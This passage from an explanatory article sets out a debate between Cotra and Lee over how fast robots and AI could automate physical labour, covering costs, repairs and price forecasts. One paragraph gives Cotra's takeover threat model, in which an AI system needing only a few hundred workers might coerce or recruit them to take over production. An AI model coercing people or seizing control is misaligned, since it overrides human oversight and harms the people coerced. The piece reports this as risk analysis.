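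Lee offers delivery robots as a counterexample. Six years before the debate, he watched a robot from the company Starship deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that such machines might soon be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profit margins held them back. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* makes a related point about software, where companies have to turn a new capability into products, learn to use them and then reorganise their work.

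He also expects that in many workplaces the cheapest arrangement will be a simple robot that does 95% to 99% of a job and a person who does the rest. For example, a bolted-down arm can pack boxes all day if somebody puts the parts beside it, and replacing that person with a humanoid robot could cost more than the wage it saves.

This is a serious problem for Cotra's forecast, because her test requires eliminating the last 1% of human labour. But if output rose a hundredfold while each unit still needed 1% of today's labour, the industry would need as many workers as it has now. With further growth, a shortage of workers could make the remaining tasks worth automating. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

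### What Cotra and Lee would watch

The two sides have argued without coming much closer to agreement. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that sceptics rely on the past 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year even as electricity and computers arrived. People who expect explosive growth look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up. She says she favours the second view.

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to measure over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would track the same things but pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If companies made huge numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands, he would take that as a sign that he was wrong, because people could redesign other machines with bigger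 knobs that poor hands could turn.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what specialised robots would show. Lee would see rapid progress in these, with few humanoids, as evidence that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress towards not needing them. She wants somebody to map that chain and track how many people it needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Coefficient Giving lists what such a supply chain would consist of among the open questions it would fund people to study.

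Public forecasts of robot prices have moved toward Cotra's view. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* showed a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. That was up from 45% in October 2025, when the question appeared beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). A low purchase price would not resolve Lee's concern about repairs.

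### If AI designs the machines and people build them

Suppose AI learns to do all the engineering but robots don't improve much. The restaurant owner asks for a delivery robot, and an AI system designs it, orders the parts and plans the assembly. A worker wearing a camera and an earpiece then puts it together, following the system's spoken instructions for each step.

Lee thinks a whole society could work this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra expects the arrangement to be brief. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she suggested that expert-level AI could use human labour to build robots and perhaps take over the whole production chain within a year or two.

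They also disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought not, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site. The number matters to Cotra because she studies whether AI could seize power. An AI system that needed only a few hundred people might coerce or recruit them, but doing that to tens of millions would be much harder.

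In the restaurant owner's case, AI would have replaced the engineering team if it also wrote the requirements and checked the design. But if the assembler finds that a bracket traps a cable and bends it out of the way without being told, the assembler has repaired the design. If every robot needs the same repair, the AI has relied on a person for a design decision, even if nobody calls that person an engineer.

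The human workforce would remain, and Forethought expects it to grow as office workers take manual jobs. How much labour AI engineers would save the owner depends on how many robots she wants. Suppose the engineering would have taken 40,000 hours, or 25 people for a year, and making each robot takes 20 hours. The engineering comes to less than two and a half minutes per robot if she wants a million, 20 hours if she wants 2,000, and 800 hours if she wants 50. AI engineers would therefore save the largest share of labour on machines that companies build in small numbers, such as printing presses.
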